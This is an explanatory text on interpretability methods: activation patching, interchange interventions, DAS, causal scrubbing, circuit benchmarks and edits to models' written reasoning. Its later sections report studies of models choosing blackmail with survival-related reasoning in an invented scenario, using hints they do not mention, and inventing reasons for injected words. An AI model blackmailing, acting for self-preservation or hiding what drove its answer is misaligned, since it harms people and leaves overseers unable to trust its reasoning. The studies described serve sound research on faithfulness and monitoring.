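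Researchers often use an effect measured in one experiment to predict the result of another. For example, if patching head B raises a logit difference by 0.5, they may assume that it would still do so after they change an earlier head, A. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one head at a time may not test this assumption.

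Suppose A outputs a number a, which is normally 1, and B computes b = 2a. Two formulas could describe the model's output:

Formula 1: a + b

Formula 2: a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

| Experiment | a | b | Formula 1 | Formula 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A only | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B only | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, keep B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

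When an experimenter patches only A, B recomputes its output, so b − 2a stays at zero. When they patch only B, a − 1 stays at zero. The extra term in formula 2 therefore never appears, whatever values they try.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much experiments can miss when they patch one component at a time. With two components, a cubic formula has 10 coefficients. The patched states lie along two straight lines that cross at the clean state. A cubic along one line has four coefficients, and the two lines share one point, so the experiments can determine only 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities, leaving 30.0% of the formula's dimensions undetermined. With five components, a cubic has 56 coefficients and the experiments determine 16 quantities, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

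These percentages apply only when the connections between components are linear. If the connection is a softmax, for example, no polynomial term is completely hidden. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches could in principle detect every cubic term, but the interaction they were most likely to miss often produced a very weak signal. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when the researchers patched both components together.

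To test directly whether B's effect carries over, Kadu and colleagues compare four runs, with Y as the output:

T = Y(both patched) − Y(A patched, B clean) − Y(A clean, B patched) + Y(neither patched)

For formula 1, T = 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0, so B has the same effect before and after A changes. For formula 2, T = 6 − (−3) − 6 + 3 = 6, so B's effect depends on A. The test adds only two runs to ordinary patching, one that patches both components and one that patches A while holding B at its clean value.

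They applied it to GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, with S-Inhibition heads as A and Name Movers as B. In each run, they measured how much changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect, as a percentage of that effect's typical size. The root-mean-square change over the states tested had a median of 2.62% across runs, and the largest change had a median of 17.4%.

This result supports reusing a Name Mover's measured effect, but the test covers only part of the circuit. It fixes the Name Mover's output, so it doesn't measure how S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Mover attends. The result is therefore compatible with the large interaction effects in the previous section, where later heads could respond to an edit.

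A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits that Kadu and colleagues had registered in advance. But a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of those heads' effects were too close to numerical noise. Their plan required every criterion to be met, so they still call the result exploratory.

A cubic formula fitted to single-patch data could not replace the extra runs. Its median error in predicting T was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming that T was zero.

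### A checklist for reading a patching paper

1. Find out what replaced the original activation. A result based only on zeros or random noise needs a check with values from a closely matched prompt.
2. Look for a comparison between edited and natural activations, with the ordinary variation among natural activations as a baseline.
3. If the researchers patched a learned direction, see whether they also patched the whole component and removed the part of the direction that later layers don't use. They should have tested the direction on examples that they didn't use to find it.
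4. If removing a component had little effect, check its direct effect and whether the researchers also removed possible backups.
5. If the paper uses a component's effect to predict what happens after another change, look for the four-run test. The largest deviation matters as well as the typical one.
6. Check which components, measures and thresholds the researchers chose before seeing the results, and whether the finding held on new prompts.

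## Testing a proposed explanation of a mechanism

Patching can show that an attention head matters for a behaviour without showing what the head computes. Wang and colleagues went further, claiming that the model performs the indirect-object task in a sequence of steps, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. Geiger and colleagues warn that such explanations can be "just-so" stories with no connection to the model's internal workings. To test an explanation, researchers write it as a small algorithm, use the algorithm to predict the results of specific edits, and make those edits in the network to check the predictions.

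### Predicting the result of a swap

A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a network that correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z. It could do this in several ways. One hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result in a particular hidden state, and then adds z.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network outputs 6 and 15. In the algorithm, replacing the base's x + y with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then copies the internal state thought to represent x + y from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, the prediction holds. This procedure is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction from an algorithm.

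An output of 12 would be weaker evidence than it seems, because rival hypotheses about the hidden state predict it too. The blog post uses a different base, (1, 3, 5), which separates some of them:

| What the copied state holds | Predicted output, base (1, 2, 3) | Predicted output, base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x only | 9 | 12 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 15 |
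| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two numbers in (1, 2, 3) with their counterparts adds 6 to the total. An experimenter should work out what the main rival explanations predict before choosing the pairs of inputs.

If the network and the algorithm agree for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The definition requires a mapping between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. Editing a part of the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then editing the matching variable. The algorithm can leave out most of the network's detail, but the variables it includes must have the same effects as the matching parts of the network.

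Nobody can test every swap in a large model, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of tested swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A network can solve a task perfectly and still score poorly if it uses a different method from the algorithm.

The score should be compared with what a swap that did nothing would score. In two-digit addition, the method taught in schools carries a 1 when the units digits add up to 10 or more. If a model uses this method, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the zero carry from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests this on two equal sets of pairs. The swap should change the answer in half the pairs in one set and in all the pairs in the other. A swap that did nothing would therefore be right for 50% of the first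 set and 0% of the second, or 25% overall, so an accuracy of 30% would be barely any evidence of a carry.

### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

In the addition example, the experimenter already had a hidden state in mind. But a model may spread x + y over many neurons that also hold other information. Suppose two neurons store s = x + y and z like this:

first neuron = 0.6s + 0.8z

second neuron = 0.8s − 0.6z

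Later computation outputs 1.4 times the first neuron plus 0.2 times the second, which equals s + z. The base (1, 2, 3) gives activations of (4.2, 0.6), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (10.2, 3.6). Copying the first neuron from the source gives an output of 14.4, and copying the second gives 6.6, neither of which is 12. Copying only the activation's component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the base activations to (7.8, 5.4), and the output is then 1.4 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 12.

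Distributed alignment search, the DAS method from the previous section, learns such directions by gradient descent. Its training targets are the answers that the algorithm predicts after each swap, and the model's weights stay fixed. When a variable needs several directions, the first section's formula for replacing part of an activation becomes

h_new = P·h_source + (I − P)·h_base

where P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the chosen subspace and I − P keeps the rest. The experimenter usually chooses the number of directions, but a version called Boundless DAS learns that too, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains.

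A high DAS score still needs the previous section's checks, on new input pairs and for dormant pathways.

### Replacing what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making edits that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. Asiaee classifies it as a resampling method because the replacement values come from other inputs.

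In the addition network, the hypothesis implies that one state depends only on x + y and another only on z. For the input (1, 2, 3), an experimenter could take the first state from a run on (2, 1, 8), which has the same x + y, and the second from a run on (7, 7, 3), which has the same z. The output should still be 6. If it changes, the states carry information missing from the hypothesis.

A hypothesis can also pass because it rules out very little. If the hypothesis is that both states depend on all three numbers, the experimenter can only replace them with values from identical inputs, so nothing changes. A pass is therefore more informative when the experimenter has replaced more of the network.

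### Scoring a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit, such as the 26 heads for the indirect-object task, usually report its faithfulness. This measures how much of the behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" means the model with every component replaced. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty model and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Like the circuit scores described earlier, faithfulness can exceed 1.

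The benchmark averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, which favours components that help the model answer correctly. It also reports the average distance from 1, which favours circuits that behave like the full model. If a small circuit scores 0.6 and a larger one scores 1.4, and both count equally, their average faithfulness is 1.0, which looks perfect, but their average distance from 1 is 0.4.

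Neither number shows what the components compute, or whether they are specific to this task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily between tasks, and that removing one damaged performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Removing a circuit made of neurons mostly damaged performance on its own task, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example of the task to the next. This could happen if the model handles different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard methods average their scores over all examples and return one circuit, so they could not detect such differences.

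### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits and variables on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The best circuit-finding method overall estimated each connection's effect from gradients, using integrated gradients to improve the estimate. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits it found had an average distance of 0.03 from the full model, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

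Patching every connection individually measures the effects that gradients only estimate. It did slightly better in GPT-2 small (0.02) but far worse in a small Qwen model (0.49 against 0.02). The runs were slow, so the researchers used fewer examples, which may explain some of this. Interactions between connections, like those between heads described earlier, may also contribute.

DAS did best overall for variables. The table shows interchange accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The random baseline, from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), swaps randomly chosen subspaces of the same size.

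| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole activation | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question, Gemma 2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) | 18 (27) |
| Position of the right option, Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 33 (33) |
| Carry in addition, Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 26 (26) |
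| Carry in addition, Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) | 26 (26) |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without those predictions, and the benchmark then selects the relevant ones. Yet individual neurons selected in the same way usually worked at least as well as the autoencoders' features for locating these variables.

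The 100% score for swapping a whole activation shows why the best layer's score can mislead. As in ordinary patching, copying the final token's activation after the last layer always copies the source's answer, so the score is not evidence of a separate variable. Testing for the position of the right option is stricter, because the correct prediction may be a letter that appears only in the base question.

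No method convincingly found the carry. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture. The Gemma results are weak compared with the random baseline of 26%, which is itself close to the 25% expected from a swap that does nothing.

Other researchers have since improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on the benchmark. Teams found better circuits by combining several methods' scores, or by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. To locate variables, one team added non-linear functions to the training of DAS. In Llama 3.1, this raised the average accuracy for identifying a city's country from 58% to 70%, but a version tested on the carry did no better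 than ordinary DAS.

Muratore and Mathis developed a method that doesn't require the experimenter to write a complete algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter lists the option labels in order and specifies that the swap should transfer the position of the chosen option from the source question to the base question. If the model favours the fourth option in the source question, the swap should make it choose the fourth option in the base question. The target is based on the unmodified model's own choice, so the method doesn't need correct answers. With the same data and amount of training, it performed about as well as DAS.

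Using the model's own answers as targets helped most when the model was wrong. In one test on science questions, Gemma 2 answered the source question incorrectly in 111 pairs. Swapping a subspace trained on the model's own answer probabilities transferred the wrong answer in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers. Experimenters studying a model's internal state should therefore not assume that the model has the right answer.

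In return, the method explains less. It can show that a subspace carries the position of the chosen option, but not how the model worked out that position. Tests with a full algorithm often have the same limitation, because interchange accuracy depends only on the outputs. For example, the benchmark's algorithm for multiple-choice questions just looks up the right position in a table.

### A map that can fit anything

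Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods may find variables that the model does not have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a general version of this claim in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). If researchers place no limit on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm that solves the same task.

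Suppose each input produces a different hidden state. A flexible enough map can use the state to identify the input, calculate x + y, and present the result as a separate coordinate. After the experimenter swaps that coordinate, the map can convert the edited coordinates into any hidden state from which the network outputs the predicted answer. Every swap then succeeds, but the map has done the addition.

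The proof assumes that every layer keeps inputs distinct and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that can produce it. It also assumes that the network solves the task, that the inputs are countable (as all finite texts are), and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are roughly true of real language models.

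In experiments on the indirect-object task, flexible maps fitted even networks that could not do the task. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening list. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained Pythia language models with random weights.

The map also affected conclusions about where a network stores a variable. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs both contained equal items or both contained unequal items. Accuracy was almost perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, but fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate in that layer.

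### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

The simplest solution is to allow only linear maps, as standard DAS does. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. The linear result therefore seems much more likely than the non-linear one to reflect something about the model.

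However, this restriction assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and there is good evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues find the linear explanation intuitive here but admit they can't justify it formally. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful comparison because if a map works equally well there, its success isn't evidence of what the network learned.

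Linear tests can fail clearly, which makes their successes more informative. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for a carry in two versions of a model that adds four-digit numbers. The learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping them gave the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 new pairs. The search covered only four layers and two positions, so the model could still store a carry elsewhere or non-linearly.

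Testing the map on new inputs is another check, because the proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that someone could learn it from limited data and use it on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, although the maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in ways that should not matter if the explanation is correct.

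Muratore and Mathis ran a test of this kind on the position of the correct option. With lowercase letters as labels, the learned subspaces transferred the position every time. When the base question used digits as labels, the transfer worked in only 45–49% of pairs, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The subspaces carry the position, but the model seems to use something else as well when the labels are digits.

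### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even with a restricted map, several explanations may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing "either" and "both", then combining them as "either but not both". It could also compute "first but not second" and "second but not first", then check whether either is true.

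Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that solved the task perfectly on their own. Labelling each neuron with a logic gate that matched its activations gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

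Some of these explanations may differ only in a connection or two, so the totals may exaggerate the disagreement. XOR also has only four input combinations, which leaves few cases where rival algorithms could make different predictions. But the problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates.

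Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but studies of parts of models have reached similar conclusions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of the neuron groups it had identified in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other prompts.

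Several circuits can also be correct at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has parallel pathways that each write the answer during step-by-step reasoning. Two circuits that describe different pathways are then both partly right, but it is harder to reconcile two algorithms that assign different roles to the same neurons.

How much it matters that several explanations fit the same model depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a model even if it isn't the only one that fits. If researchers want to know which algorithm the model actually runs, choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because having one more neuron in its circuit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

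Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. For the addition network, an output of 12 from the first pair rules out the hypotheses that the state holds the whole sum or is unused, but leaves x + y, x + z and y + z. An output of 14 from the second pair then leaves only x + y among the hypotheses in the table.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to language models. A model deciding which of two quantities is larger could work out the overall size of each, or compare the numbers and the units separately. The study trained DAS on variables from both explanations. Swapping the differences in number and unit changed the models' decisions more strongly than swapping the overall sizes. This favours the explanation based on separate comparisons over the one based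 on overall size, though an untested third explanation might fit better still.

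## Rewriting the model's own reasoning and earlier output

The last three sections covered edits to calculations inside the network. When a model writes out its reasoning, part of the calculation passes through the text, because each token it samples becomes input for the next. Researchers can edit that text partway through without access to the weights, as long as the software accepts a partly written reply.

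The reasoning is a mediator between the question and the answer, but the question stays in the input, so the answer can also depend directly on the question. A model adding 17 and 25 may use its written step "7 + 5 = 12", or it may get 42 straight from the question and write the steps anyway. The text looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires editing the step and checking whether the answer changes.

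### Four edits and what they test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used four edits to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Later studies have built on these edits.

| Edit | What the model does next | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Answers at once | Whether the answer depends on the missing part |
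| Put a mistake in one sentence | Writes the rest, then answers | Whether the answer follows the text |
| Reword the beginning | Writes the rest, then answers | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Answers at once | Whether extra tokens help merely by allowing more computation |

They applied these edits to a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. Here are four of the tests, with the share of changed answers averaged over the different places where they made the edit:

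| Test | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. A model can also rely on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, because it corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

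Adding mistakes to the reasoning changed more answers than cutting it did on every test, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The model writes new reasoning after an added mistake, and this can change the answer even without a mistake. Measuring this effect requires a control in which the model continues from the original sentence.

Dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. So neither extra computation nor a code hidden in the wording seems to explain why reasoning helped this model. The result with dots is weaker evidence, because dots are unlike the text the model learned from.

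Larger models relied less on their reasoning in most of the tests, but size may not be the main factor. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites later work in which reliance depended on how much computation a problem needed and whether the model had been trained to reason.

### Planted arithmetic errors

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a grade-school problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, an equation in those steps had the wrong result. Each model saw 100 problems with this edit:

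| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after a planted error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 96.4% | 78.4% | −18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | −56 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% | −7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | +1 |

Small models suffered most. Qwen's drop is a net loss of three problems, which could easily be chance.

Other edits had smaller effects. Changing units partway through lowered scores by 8.6 points on average, even though the converted values were correct and some questions never specified a unit. Adding a false equation and attributing it to the problem's author lowered scores by 2.8 points, skipping steps by 2.2, and adding irrelevant remarks by 0.4.

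In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and another friend takes half of the total. The planted step was 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash was given the false step 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also recovered from that error, but without pointing it out. Writing 89 instead of 33 is easier to notice than writing 54 instead of 56, so the results also depend on which errors the experimenter plants.

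If researchers plant an error in a model's reasoning and the model still answers correctly, the result is ambiguous. The model may have noticed the error and corrected it, which is a strength. Or the answer may never have depended on the written step, in which case someone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning learns little about how it reached the answer.

Reading the rest of the reply doesn't settle how the model handled a planted error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in Gemma 2 9B's own correct solutions and had a language model classify the 21,238 continuations as ending in a wrong answer, openly correcting the error, or reaching the right answer without comment. Changing the classifier's instructions moved the share of right answers classified as "without comment" from 4% to 89%.

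Wrong answers were much easier to classify. They followed 3.9% of planted errors on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The task mattered far more than the kind of error. Numerical errors led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic.

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps constrain the answer more when the problem is hard for the model. But hard problems are also harder to check, so weaker checking could produce the same pattern. The model is also less reliable on these problems, so it might have got some of them wrong even without the planted error. However, the continuations that went wrong reused more words from the planted text, which suggests that the error caused many of the failures.

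Asking for an immediate answer would help separate the explanations, because the model then has no room to write a correction. The experimenter runs each problem with the correct steps, with the planted error and with no steps at all. For Mark's buttons, the explanations predict these answers:

| Text before the immediate answer | Model doesn't need the steps | Model needs them and corrects errors only in writing | Model needs them and corrects errors silently |
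|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps (56) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Planted error (54) | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| No steps | 28 | Often wrong | Often wrong |

Answering correctly without the reasoning steps doesn't show that a model ignores them when they are present. The model may use another method only when the steps are missing, just as a backup attention head may matter only after the main one is removed.

In some systems, the written reasoning drives the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in writing before it navigates. Replacing the reasoning changed the model's decisions, even though the images, instructions and weights stayed the same. This happened even when the new reasoning was still plausible and reversed only the conclusion about which way to go.

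### Foreign text and the model's own samples

If a planted sentence is one the model would never have written, the model may react to its oddness rather than its content, much as a network may respond strangely to an off-distribution activation. Aravindan and Kejriwal, for example, took their partial solutions from the dataset rather than from the models.

Jia and Mu reply that models increasingly work with text they did not write, such as search results, tool outputs and other agents' reasoning. Planted errors are a reasonable test of those uses. To study a model's ordinary reasoning, the experimenter can instead let the model write the replacement.

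Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with sentence resampling:

1. Choose a sentence in a piece of reasoning.
2. Keep the text up to and including that sentence, and have the model finish it 100 times.
3. Cut the text just before the sentence and have the model finish it another 100 times, writing something new in its place.
4. Discard runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
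5. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the answer is 19. Suppose the chosen sentence proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the runs give these invented counts:

| Runs | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
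|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept (100 runs) | 80 | 20 |
| Replaced by a similar sentence (40 runs) | 32 | 8 |
| Replaced by a different sentence (60 runs) | 18 | 42 |

Let p(a) be the share of runs with answer a when the sentence stays, and q(a) the share when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

importance = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

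= 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58

A value of 0 would mean that the two sets of answers had the same distribution. Including the 40 similar replacements would make q an even split and reduce the result to 0.22, understating the sentence's effect. The divergence has no sign, so one needs the accuracies, 80% and 30%, to see that the sentence helped. Sampling noise alone would produce a value of about 0.01 with this many runs. (The next section explains how reusing the same random numbers allows a comparison of single replies.)

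In the real run, the model's expected accuracy fell over sentences 6 to 12, as the model leaned towards the wrong answer, 20. Expected accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13, which began the conversion to decimal. Demanding an immediate answer after sentence 13 misses this rise, because by then the model has chosen the right method but hasn't yet done the calculation.

The same difference appeared across 20 solutions to 10 problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Calculations seemed most important with forced answers, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more with resampling. Once the model has chosen a method, it will probably do the necessary calculation even if one sentence changes. The sample is small, and Bogdan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

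A model may also write the removed idea again a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling in *Thought Branches* until the idea stayed out of the remaining reasoning. They studied four models in an invented scenario where a model can blackmail someone. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often it chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The stated wish to survive therefore doesn't seem to drive the choice, although the scenario could still influence the model in ways it doesn't write down.

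Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate into a model's reasoning. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in another context. None of these changed the final decision much. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point in its reasoning had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

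The immediate effects were more alike. In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed soon after 62–65% of the foreign sentences and 67% of the model's own. This suggests the models often responded to foreign sentences but later returned to their original plans. The model's own sentences may also have given reasons that fitted the situation better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a sentence being foreign. Resampling also can't easily test a sentence that the model would almost never write, though an attacker might insert one.

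### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In hint experiments, researchers edit a question to include a hint about its answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models this way in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

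To decide whether a model used a hint, *Lie to Me* (2026) asks each question with and without it, and counts the hint as influential if the answer changes to the option it suggests. Some answers would change even without the hint. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the measured rate is 25%. But if 30 answers switch to the same option when the question is repeated without the hint, the hint caused only about 170 of the switches. The reasoning could mention the hint in up to 50 of those 170, or 29%.

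The result also depends on which text the experimenter reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where hints had influenced 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A keyword search can't show whether the model relied on the hint or mentioned it in passing.

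Reasoning that never mentions the hint may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection and tests it by replacing the reasoning with three dots while leaving the hint in the question. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it.

Macar and colleagues moved reasoning produced with a hint into a prompt without the hint, much as activation patching moves an internal state between runs. They chose 40 questions on which a hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence after the question without the hint and sampled 100 answers, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on.

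The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences of the reasoning were added, so the hint influenced the answer partly through many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Some of the rise is unsurprising, because any reasoning that ends at a particular wrong answer should make that answer more likely. Reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint would be a useful comparison.

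The same approach can show how a name affects a hiring decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge résumés under different names and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence in its reasoning. For example, remarks that the candidate was overqualified lowered the chance. The reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender, but the names changed which considerations it covered, which helped explain the difference in decisions.

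### Placing a word in the model's reply

Text edits can also test how a model explains its earlier output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident. This supports the objection about foreign text, since it shows that models can sometimes recognise words they did not choose.

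Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, before the placed word. The text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional. It also invented a reason for thinking of bread, so its explanation was false even though the added vector had affected its answer.

The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. A vector for a different, randomly chosen word served as a control to check that the effect depended on the matching concept. Adding the matching vector after the placed word did not produce a similar effect. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the layers and largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

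In Lindsey's interpretation, the model compares the word with its earlier internal state, which includes a prediction of what it was about to output. This could be a fairly simple check of whether the word was likely. Alternatively, the vector may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, so that "bread" became a natural response. The models could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector did not simply overwrite the text. But this doesn't show whether they consulted an earlier intention or worked out afresh what would fit the altered state.

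Follow-up studies have mostly examined a related experiment, in which Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Critics have suggested that such injections may make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, or that the model detects only that something is unusual.

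*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that a model could not pass just by becoming more likely to say "yes". The researchers added a concept vector at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asked the model which position had changed. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the edit from its own reply. Three open-weight models identified the right position 44–66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The models correctly answered "none" in 63–89% of unedited runs. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the models' success.

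Activation patching then identified two groups of attention heads. Changing the outputs of one group affected whether the model reported any position, and changing the other affected which position it reported. Zou and colleagues chose concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts in general. They argue that detecting an unusual internal state can itself count as introspection, so part of the dispute is about how to define the term.

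## Changing output probabilities and decisions

The previous section covered edits to text that a model has already written. An experimenter can also intervene earlier, after the model has scored every possible next token but before the software picks one. Similar interventions work on systems that turn a score into a decision, such as whether to grant a loan.

### Masking and boosting tokens

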